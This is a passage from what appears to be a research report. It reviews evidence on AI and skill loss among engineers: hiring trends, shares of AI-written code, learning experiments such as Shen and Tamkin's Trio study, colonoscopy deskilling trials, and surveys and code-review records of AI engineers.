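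When they allow for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap falls to 9, and in a second sample the remaining effect could be chance. They suggest that AI may harm occupations with many graduates because it is good at the written knowledge that formal education teaches, but other problems specific to graduates would produce the same pattern. The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Their relative position has fallen by about 30 points since mid-2020, but 13 of those points only reversed the boom. Gan, using a different classification of jobs, finds that white-collar occupations that mostly produce things have grown more slowly than those that mostly check them in every period since 2012, with no break in the trend after 2022.

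Two more studies found little effect from AI. According to Temple University (2026), Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined the summer of 2026, which they consider perhaps the first in which AI was common enough at work to affect graduates noticeably. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of US households, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer with previous summers. They found no spike in unemployment, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting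 graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change this.

This result is compatible with a loss of beginners in computing. Fairlie and Wu measure how many graduates have no job, whereas the payroll study measures how many young people have jobs in particular occupations. A computer science graduate who works in a shop is employed, but she isn't learning to run a data pipeline. Gioino (2026) reports in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022* that graduates in exposed subjects are settling for jobs in retail and food service. To follow such people, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) measure exposure in *Graduating Into Disruption* by what graduates studied instead of where they work now. Computing is also a small part of the graduate market. The information sector employs only 2.3% of young college graduates, according to the Economic Policy Institute, so even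 a severe slump there would barely change the overall rate.

The cause of the decline in junior hiring is still unsettled, and AI and remote work may well both contribute. Beginners who aren't hired don't learn the work in either case, but the cause affects the remedy and what happens to the beginners who are hired. Lambert and Schindler think remote work discourages junior hiring because it makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning. If so, those who get jobs also learn less from the experts around them, much as Collins's laser builders struggled until they visited a working laboratory. Lambert and Schindler are optimistic that better management can fix this. If AI is doing beginners' tasks more cheaply, employers have less reason to address the problem.

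### Few signs of departures

The typical employer is keeping its workers longer than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find in payroll data that the separation rate, the share of workers who leave an employer, has fallen at all ages since 2022, as has hiring. Among young people, the rate has fallen at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. However, they also mention tentative evidence from California of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, and The Korea Times notes that large employers such as Amazon are cutting staff.

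Researchers can learn little about any one team from an average over millions of workers. If one person holds most of a company's knowledge of a system (a truck factor of one), the company can lose that knowledge when the person leaves, even in a year when departures nationally are low. Researchers also cannot use the payroll records to find out whether machine-learning expertise is becoming concentrated in a few firms, because ADP removes the employers' names.

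Beginners, at least, may be spreading out among smaller employers. Universities told the Associated Press that most of their graduates find work, but increasingly at smaller businesses that want help working out what to do with AI. One graduate, Jack Zemke, got his first job at a civil engineering firm that wanted an AI "evangelist", then left after a year for an AI start-up. A graduate in a job like that may have no expert to learn from, and if he is the only person who understands what he built, the firm loses that understanding when he leaves. Large technology companies are less at risk when someone leaves, but they are hiring fewer beginners.

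### Work handed to AI

The largest numbers concern practitioners who stay in their jobs. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues cited a figure from Google's parent company that AI generated 50% of Google's new code. Bodkin and colleagues give a later figure of 75% or more for Google and two other developers. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its products and tools) in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The companies measured themselves and may not count in the same way. Code can count as AI-written whether an engineer dictated the change line by line or asked for a whole feature.

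The share of code written by AI also does not show how much code people still write. If AI writes 80% of a company's code, its engineers write as much as they used to if total output has grown fivefold, and half as much if it has grown two and a half times. Output per engineer has grown, so the loss of practice is smaller than the percentages suggest. But engineers also maintain their understanding of a system by reading and debugging it, which the percentages do not measure. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". This is only one person's account, but a count of written lines would miss the loss of practice he describes.

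Anthropic's index of how much of its research and development Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to the company's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. On the index's scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from start to finish after a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. More than 90% of the work was rated at least "AI collaborates", a lower level.

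Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and it has a commercial interest in how capable Claude appears. Still, a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is probably too large to be explained by generous scoring alone. It is less clear how much of the work people understood because, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, a person can supervise and approve work in the sense of this definition without understanding it. The definition would count an engineer who studies each result closely the same as one who glances at it before clicking "approve".

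The figures also come from the companies that build the most capable AI and presumably use it most, so they are a better guide to what will happen to Claude's own serving software than to what will happen at the insurer, where engineers may still write the document feed by hand. And they combine work on developing new models with work on maintaining old ones.

### When a shortage would appear

Healthy numbers of senior staff today are weak evidence against the claim, because today's seniors started long before the fall in hiring. Gan sets this out in a simple model. It separates execution, which is producing a first version of something, from evaluation, which is judging whether that version is right, and it assumes that people learn to evaluate by executing. The number of senior evaluators then follows

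$$S_{t+1} = (1-\delta)S_t + \mu N_{t-L}$$

Here $S_t$ is the number of seniors in year $t$, $\delta$ is the share who leave the profession each year, $N_{t-L}$ is the number of beginners who entered $L$ years earlier, and $\mu$ is the share of them who become seniors.

Suppose it takes eight years to become a senior, 3.3% of seniors leave each year (a rate that Gan uses for illustration), and the number of beginners drops permanently by 19%. The number of seniors would stay the same for eight years, then be about 3% lower after 13 years and about 5% lower after 18. It would take decades to approach the full 19%. An employer would have plenty of time to respond, but would see very little warning in the number of seniors.

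In the model's second equation, a person's ability to evaluate grows with the execution work she does herself and fades without it, so beginners who hand their tasks to AI become seniors who judge less well. A headcount would not show this decline. Gan says that the delayed shortage is an untested prediction. A check for an early effect on the employment of young workers found none, but it used data that leave out hiring, where the payroll study found the change.

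Testing the prediction would require a measure of what people understand, and no such series seems to exist. Bodkin and colleagues note that none of the figures Anthropic and OpenAI publish about automation covers their staff's understanding. The closest published figure is how often people step in while an agent works, but an engineer may step in because she has spotted a design flaw or only because a test failed. Chan and colleagues' proposed figures on headcount and how researchers spend their time would be useful, but would not show whether anyone can explain a particular system. The insurer needs to know how many people, if any, understand its document feed. It could find out by asking its engineers to explain the feed without help, but no labour survey collects this information.

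## Experiments and field tests: what people can do without the automation

Researchers can test whether people can still diagnose a fault by themselves by letting them work with automation for a while and then testing them without it. A headcount of the remaining engineers doesn't measure this. A low score can mean that people never learned the skill or that they lost it, and to show loss, researchers need a measurement from before the automation arrived. Recent experiments with AI are mostly about learning, while the evidence on skill loss comes mainly from pilots and doctors.

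### Learning a programming library with AI help

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment on learning an unfamiliar tool to finish a task, as engineers often do. They recruited 52 people who used Python at least once a week, most of them professional or freelance developers. More than half had been coding for seven years or longer. None had used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programs, which keep several jobs going at once. For example, an asynchronous server can start on a second customer's question while the first waits for data.

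Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of the participants a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It had access to their code and could write the full solution if they asked. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes in total to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones.

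Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, worth 27 points, without AI. It covered the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because a programmer can correct a syntax error with a quick search.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average. Shen and Tamkin give this gap as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was about three quarters of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual scores vary (d = 0.738). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one experiment in a hundred (p = 0.010).

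The AI group finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). Some members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. AI did help people finish, since four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second task and everyone with it completed both.

Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because its members made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio itself, so people could not fix them without learning how it worked. The gap in quiz scores was largest on the debugging questions, which fits Bainbridge's point that people learn diagnosis by acting and seeing the results. Shen and Tamkin did not preregister this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score, but debugging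 is the ability that repair depends on most.

There are good reasons to trust the main result. In early pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so Shen and Tamkin switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship, but Anthropic sells coding assistants, so the opposite finding would have suited its commercial interests better.

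Participants without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, although only four people in the study had less than four years of experience. Senior engineers are also beginners with tools they have never used, and the software around AI models changes often, so failure to learn is a risk for senior staff as well as for new graduates.

The experiment does not show how long the gap lasts. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, and someone who learns little about Trio at first may learn it with repeated use. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further because they require less from the user than a chat assistant does. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it.

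### Six ways of using the assistant

The average for the AI group hides large differences between people. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | People | What they did | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | 2 | Had the assistant write the code, then asked questions about it | 86% | 24 minutes |
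| Code with explanation | 3 | Asked for code and an explanation together | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Conceptual questions | 7 | Asked only about ideas and fixed their own errors | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Delegation | 4 | Had the assistant write everything | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Growing reliance | 4 | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Debugging by AI | 4 | Repeatedly had the assistant check or fix their code | 24% | 31 minutes |

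The people who debugged with AI did worst and were also the slowest. Those who asked for explanations took only a few minutes longer than those who delegated everything. A manager might conclude that engineers can use AI without losing understanding if they ask enough questions.

That may be true, but the comparison does not establish it. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned people to have AI or not, but the participants chose how to use it. Someone who asks about concepts may already know more about asynchronous programs, or may care more about learning. The best result comes from two people. Earlier knowledge also seems to have affected scores. In both halves of the experiment, people who spent less time actively coding scored higher, probably because the experienced programmers were quicker and knew more to begin with.

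To find out whether asking questions causes better learning, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people to use the assistant in different ways.

### Taking AI away after a quarter of an hour

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments on what people do just after losing AI help, with 1,222 participants recruited online in the United States. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and one group had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had been given the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. The AI group solved 57% of them and the other group 74%. The AI group also skipped more problems, 20% against 11%.

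This experiment was flawed because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a test that people with AI could pass by copying answers. Some weak participants therefore stayed in the AI group while equally weak ones were excluded from the other group. The second experiment used a short test without AI to decide whom to exclude, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%). The smaller gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a gap of 13 points.

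The second experiment also shows that comparing people by how they used the AI can be misleading. People who said they mostly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. But people who had the AI and said they did not use it solved 89%, well above the 77% of the group that never had it. An assistant they did not use cannot have taught them fractions, so they were presumably better or more motivated from the start, even though the groups had looked similar on three easy problems at the beginning. The people in Shen and Tamkin's six patterns of use could also have differed in this way before they used the AI.

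This result is hard to class as either failure to learn or skill decay. The participants had learned fractions long before, and fifteen minutes is too short for an old skill to decay much. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work seem more tiresome, and that people who never struggle do not find out what they are capable of. A simpler explanation is that the AI group had practised less on the harder problems.

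An engineer whose coding agent stops working during an incident might be affected in either way. However, Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. They also paid participants the same whether or not they solved the problems, while an engineer with a broken product has strong reasons to keep trying.

Studies in schools and universities have used more realistic learning tasks. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) where high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to tutor them reduced the harm. Barcaui (2025) found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI. These students failed to learn something they would otherwise have learned.

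The experiment closest to machine-learning work is a data science study by Wiles and colleagues, described by Shen and Tamkin. Consultants without technical training could do more technical work with AI, but they lost that ability when the AI was taken away. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton. The consultants had no technical skill that could decay, so the study shows that doing the work with AI had not taught them to do it alone. If the insurer put such people in charge of its document feed, it might have a working feed that nobody there could repair without AI.

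Older tools often did less harm to learning. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that students who used calculators became better at calculation and problem-solving. But a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a generative AI system can do the whole problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* gives this as a reason AI might be worse, and notes that the evidence for it is still early and weak.

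None of these experiments took AI away from engineers who already knew a system well, or tested anyone on training or running a model. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that causal evidence of deskilling in software engineering is still pending. That is fair for skill decay, but Shen and Tamkin provide some causal evidence of failure to learn, from a one-hour experiment with one software library.

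### Pilots who mostly watch

Airline pilots have flown with automation for decades, so they provide better evidence of what happens to a skill people already have. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested pilots in a simulator and separated hand-flying from the thinking that flying requires. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, hand-flying skills remained largely intact, but the pilots were weak at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Their minds also wandered more.

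For an engineer, the equivalent of hand-flying might be writing a correct loop or remembering a command. The thinking skills would be those the insurer's engineer uses to decide whether bad answers come from the data, the code, the chips or the training. If software resembles flying in this respect, a company could test its engineers on writing code, see them do well, and wrongly conclude that they can still diagnose faults.

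The comparison has limits. Losing track of the situation is more dangerous for a pilot in flight than for an engineer, who usually has more time. But an aircraft's controls stay much the same for years, while an engineer who stops reading code for a few months may come back to a system with different parts.

### Doctors on days without AI

The best-known field study of lost skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It measured how well doctors found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. When the rate is higher, patients are less likely to develop cancer later.

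In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the system was on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors did both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

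The doctors were experts and the researchers had measured their performance before the AI was introduced, so this is evidence about losing skill rather than failing to learn it. Such evidence is rare, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

#### Objections to the study

Critics point out that the patients differed before and after the AI arrived. More of the later patients were men and more had sedation, and Budzyń and colleagues note that both changes would normally raise detection. But the later patients were also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas are much more common in older people. The drop in detection remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust properly for why each patient was examined, which was unknown for more than a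 third of the patients.

The doctors were also busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and that tired or hurried doctors might find less. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They accept that this could have affected the result. They also have no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether the doctors were rushing.

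The examinations done *with* AI in those three months are another reason for doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate before AI was introduced. If AI helps and the doctors had only lost unaided skill, the rate with AI should have been at least as high as the earlier one. A change in patients or workload could lower the rates both with and without AI. However, this second drop was not statistically significant, and less attentive doctors might also have done worse with AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that trials have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse.

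*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports another objection, that two secondary measures did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, roughly the same proportion as the main result, but the data were too variable to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed level, but doctors found so few that even a fall of nearly half would have been within the margin of error.

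The small number of doctors is a more serious problem because the drop was uneven. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good period to be followed by a more ordinary one.

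#### Lost practice or lost attention

Even if AI caused the whole drop, it probably did not do so by reducing the doctors' practice. They did 648 unaided colonoscopies in the later period, only 18% fewer than before, and that count excludes the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived. The doctors had an average of more than 27 years' experience, so three months of slightly less practice should not have lowered their detection rate by a fifth.

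Lost attention is a better explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI, as if they were waiting for the system to mark something. A habit like that could form within weeks and disappear as quickly. The engineering equivalent would be someone who still knows how to review a change but no longer looks closely because the coding agent is usually right.

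In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer the more favourable explanation that doctors may be moving their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination, such as inspecting the whole surface of the bowel. The letter's writers argue that this shift is unsafe only if hospitals do not preserve the skills needed when AI is missing or wrong. Budzyń and two of his co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that better trials must determine whether the effect is real.

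#### A later trial in Norway

A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

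| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the Norwegian trial, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times their odds before it (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69. The Norwegian result is evidence against a loss that large, but it does not rule out a smaller one. The two studies also measured slightly different things.

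Both results could be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a change in attention better than a decayed skill. The experienced Norwegian doctors also had less reason to depend on AI, because it had not helped them find more polyps.

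Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, who found that detection without AI held steady over the three years after AI was introduced. The doctors may have been improving with experience over that time, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

For the inexperienced doctors, the relevant danger is failing to learn. They found more polyps with AI, but the difference between their results before and after using it almost vanished when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The doctors had learned nothing lasting from the AI. It is unclear whether using it also stopped them learning, because the trial had no similar group that trained without AI. They might have improved more without it during the 17 months that passed, on average, between the first phase and the last. Three of the seven also did no more than 25 colonoscopies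 in the last phase.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that learning with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies. The study covered only six doctors and used past records, so other differences between the trainees could explain the result. It still gives some reason not to assume that every kind of AI help harms beginners. A system that marks a polyp gives a trainee an example to learn from, whereas Shen and Tamkin's assistant could provide a finished answer.

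### What practice preserves

Many people recommend regular work without AI as the remedy for skill decay. Bainbridge suggested a version of this for plant operators. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, and to track doctors' results with and without it separately. In another letter to the same journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov ask for similar sessions and formal competence tests for trainees.

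The remedy is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that it works. Mori told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

The Polish study is close to an accidental test of regular days without AI. The centres switched the AI off on some days, and the doctors did 47% of their later colonoscopies without it, far more than any employer would be likely to require. If AI did reduce their detection rate, this unaided work did not prevent it. If something else caused the drop, the study does not show whether such days help. Either way, the study does not support the idea that regular days without AI are enough, though they might still protect people who would otherwise do no unaided work.

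The Norwegian trial is more encouraging about recovery. Doctors who went back to working entirely without AI did about as well as before. Their results were averaged over the whole phase, so a brief dip in the first few days would not show. If the work can wait, though, a skill that returns within days is almost as good for an employer as one that never faded.

The type of practice probably matters too. If hand-flying skill lasts better than diagnostic skill, a rule that pilots must fly by hand for a certain number of hours mainly exercises the skill that needs less practice. Hand-flying skill may also fade, since Budzyń and his co-authors cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation reduces pilots' manual skills. The safest programme would include practice in both hand-flying and diagnosis.

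Shen and Tamkin found a similar result for code. Participants who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it. Typing code without thinking about it does not seem to teach much. An employer that wants its engineers to keep the ability to repair its systems should therefore have them diagnose faults without AI, not just write a fixed share of code by hand.

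That remedy is for people who once had the skill. Beginners need help that leaves them something to work out. Bastani and colleagues' tutor is the best evidence for this, because the researchers decided which students used it, but the tutor removed only part of the harm.

### How much of this applies to AI engineers

An hour-long experiment can show that people learn less from a task when AI does part of it, but not how large the loss becomes over a year. An engineer who uses Trio every week may make up the loss, because she will have many more chances to learn it, especially when something breaks. Or the gaps in her understanding may add up as she builds each new feature on code she never understood. The second outcome is more likely if her coding agent also fixes what breaks.

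Testing people without AI is also stricter than most real work, because an engineer will usually have an AI assistant during an incident. Her unaided performance matters most when the assistant is unavailable or wrong, or when nobody can tell whether it is wrong. AI companies have a particular reason to worry about losing the assistant, because the model their engineers use for debugging may be the one that has failed.

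Evidence from colonoscopy could overstate or understate the risk for engineers. A doctor has one chance to notice a growth as it passes across the screen, so a lapse of attention does more harm than it would for an engineer who can reread a log. But the AI only marks growths, and the doctor still steers the instrument and inspects the bowel, whereas a coding agent can do an entire repair by itself. The Norwegian result is therefore reassuring about tools that assist people, but much less so about tools that do their work for them for months at a time.

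Doctors and pilots also need mostly general skills, since one patient's bowel is much like another's and aircraft of the same type are nearly identical. Besides general skills, the insurer's engineer needs to know her own document feed. A test on fractions, a public library or a flight simulator would not show whether she had lost that knowledge.

Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials for doctors, in which each doctor works for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order. An AI company could run the same kind of trial with its engineers. After each period, it would plant faults in a copy of its serving software or data pipeline, ask the engineers to find the causes without AI, and measure how long each engineer takes and how often she blames the wrong part. Some faults should be in parts that agents have recently changed and some in parts that have stayed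 the same, to separate lost knowledge of the system from lost skill.

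## Surveys and code-review records from AI engineering

Until an AI company runs such a trial, the closest evidence on practitioners comes from surveys of engineers and records of their code reviews. In the surveys, engineers report that they debug with AI, consult less documentation and ask colleagues fewer questions. The records suggest that people review each new line of code less closely than in 2024. But at a company that nearly doubled its output with AI, the share of changes that engineers had to undo did not rise.

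### What Anthropic's engineers think they are losing

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff working with Claude Code, its coding agent, in February and August of that year. Some of these people train or run Claude, so the study is more relevant to this report's question than most surveys of programmers.

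Debugging was the most common use. Every day, 55% of respondents used Claude to debug and 42% had it explain existing code. They estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. Still, more than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work, because they kept checking what Claude produced. In the transcripts, people stepped in less often over time. Claude's longest run of actions without human input rose from an average of about 10 in February to about 21 in August, and people sent about a third fewer messages per session.

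In the interviews, some engineers worried about losing what they used to learn by accident. One explained that anyone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of code and documentation unrelated to the fault, and learns how the system works along the way. This happens less with Claude because it goes straight to the problem. At the insurer, an engineer looking for the cause of truncated questions might read through the document feed and notice how it treats renewed policies. If an agent fixes the truncation in five minutes, she has no reason to open the feed, and nobody will notice the gap in her knowledge until the feed breaks.

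People also ask one another less, though about half the staff reported no change in how their teams worked together. One employee sends 80 to 90% of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but said the juniors got better answers and learned faster. Juniors may well learn more about programming in general this way. But Collins's laser builders needed to know things they had not thought to ask about, and a senior colleague who watches a junior work can notice gaps that the junior's questions would not reveal.

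One engineer did some tasks by hand because they knew a great deal about their team's code that Claude did not, and explaining it would have taken longer than doing the work. A team loses this kind of knowledge when someone leaves, and it was evidently still useful in 2025, even at a company with very good coding agents.

The central worry is that engineers have to supervise Claude to use it well, but the coding skills this takes may fade if Claude does the coding. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". One interviewee was much more concerned about it than about being able to do the work alone. A security engineer described a case where Claude proposed a clever but dangerous solution, as a talented junior engineer might, and only someone with experience would have seen the danger.

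Bainbridge described the same problem in factories, but an engineer, unlike a plant operator, can choose which tasks to automate and keep some for practice. Some engineers at Anthropic deliberately keep tasks that they know Claude could do. Others described trusting Claude with more and more work. One compared this to using Google Maps at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. Each step is reasonable if the tool has been right so far, so an engineer may never notice a point at which to stop.

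### Why some engineers are not worried

Several interviewees were relaxed about losing skills, for different reasons. One said AI still made them think problems through and had sped up their learning. Another had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code well. A third admitted to getting worse as a software engineer but said the skills could come back if needed. A fourth thought worrying about getting "rusty" made sense only if coding went back to how it was, which they did not expect.

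The third engineer may be right about general skill, which the Norwegian doctors seemed to keep, but not about knowledge of a system that agents have since rewritten. The fourth engineer has a good answer to the fear of losing the ability to write code by hand. To answer the paradox of supervision, which is about judging code, the engineer would also have to show that something other than a skilled person can check Claude's work.

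Anthropic quotes the interviews without counting opinions, so the study does not show which view is more common. It also did not test anyone's skills. About half the survey responses came from posts in the company's chat channels. For the rest, the researchers contacted 207 people directly, and 31% replied. The interviewees were the first 53 to respond, so people with strong opinions are probably overrepresented. Responses were not anonymous, and staff may have hesitated to criticise their employer's product, which would make their worries more believable than their enthusiasm.

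The study is also old for this subject. Staff were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic's later figures on AI-written code suggest that staff now delegate much more to AI.

### Debugging, documentation and trust in colleagues

Surveys of engineers elsewhere give a similar picture, though their questions are better and their respondents less relevant. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, put the same questions to professional engineers, all users of AI coding assistants, in October 2024 and April 2025. The first round had 158 participants and the second had 101, with 95 taking part in both.

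By the second round, 82% said they spent less time writing code. Reviewing was the only one of six tasks that took more time on average, and the increase was slight. People who took part in both rounds shifted from creating code towards checking it. Vella and Blincoe propose the name "supervisory engineering work" for directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes, which they think the usual task categories partly miss. They also cite an analysis of open-source projects by Xu and colleagues, who used activity logs instead of opinions. After GitHub's Copilot assistant arrived, core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and produced 19% less of their own.

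Participants reported that the time they spent debugging hardly changed. Their ratings averaged 2.84 in both rounds, on a scale where 3 means "about the same". This could be because AI explains error messages quickly but also produces faults that people have to fix, and participants described both. The ratings do not show whether the engineer or the assistant worked out what was wrong.

Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) come closer to answering that in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*. Between June and September 2026, they asked 48 people, 33 of them software engineers, to rate how far 26 statements applied to their programming with and without AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

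| Statement | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I search documentation or forums | 4.19 | 2.46 | −1.73 |
| I step through code with a debugger | 3.92 | 2.69 | −1.23 |
| I have control over design and architecture | 4.54 | 3.38 | −1.17 |
| I read documentation to solve a problem | 4.25 | 3.31 | −0.94 |
| I talk through technical problems with colleagues | 4.00 | 3.06 | −0.94 |
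| I lose track of what a piece of code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 | +0.88 |
| I review other developers' code | 3.92 | 3.25 | −0.67 |
| I am unable to determine why a program is failing | 2.62 | 3.00 | +0.38 (could be chance) |
| I find and fix bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 | −0.10 (practically unchanged) |

These engineers say they fix bugs as much as ever, but with less stepping through code, less reading and less discussion. If they are right, a company could keep repairing its systems at the usual rate while its engineers learned less from each repair.

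AI explanations do not seem to fully make up for the reading they replace, since Mali and colleagues' respondents say they lose track of their own code more often. They may still be a faster way to learn some of the same things. Some of Vella and Blincoe's participants used AI to understand old code and unfamiliar languages, and said it worked well. For public libraries, a good explanation can probably replace an hour of reading.

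Code review rose slightly in the first survey and fell in the second, but the surveys asked different questions. Vella and Blincoe asked about "reviewing code", which an engineer could take to include reading an AI assistant's suggestions, while Mali and colleagues asked about reviewing other developers' changes. Engineers may be reading more code from their own AI assistants and less from their colleagues. If so, each would know less about the parts of the system that others maintain, and the truck factor would fall.

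Trust in colleagues' understanding came up only in written comments. One of Vella and Blincoe's participants said they trust heavy AI users "much less to know what exactly their code is doing" when reviewing their code. Another had seen junior colleagues, left alone with AI, get much further with unsuitable solutions to the wrong problem. Nobody knows how common these views are, since neither survey included a rating question on the subject. Such a question would be worth adding, because a reviewer who can't rely on the author's explanation has to work out the whole change alone.

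All these answers are opinions, and engineers can badly misjudge their own work. In a randomised trial that Vella and Blincoe cite, AI made developers 19% slower, but they believed it had made them 20% faster. Mali and colleagues found a sign of bias in the other direction. Nine further respondents, who had never programmed with AI, expected it to reduce their bug-fixing by 1.78 points, while users reported almost no reduction. Some of the users' more negative answers could reflect similar expectations. The drop was also larger among people with at least five years' experience, who may remember more clearly what work was like without AI, or may miss it.

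### Fewer comments on each line of code

Code-review records do not depend on anyone's memory. Bodkin and colleagues analysed public code from 224 organisations involved in AI development, comparing early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose by 183%, from about 6,300 lines to 17,700. By the end, 17% of proposed changes carried traces of AI. Many tools leave no trace, so the changes "without detected AI use" certainly include some that AI wrote.

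People other than the author reviewed about 80% of merged changes without detected AI use, roughly the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted projects by number of core contributors instead of number of changes.

By June 2026, however, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes.

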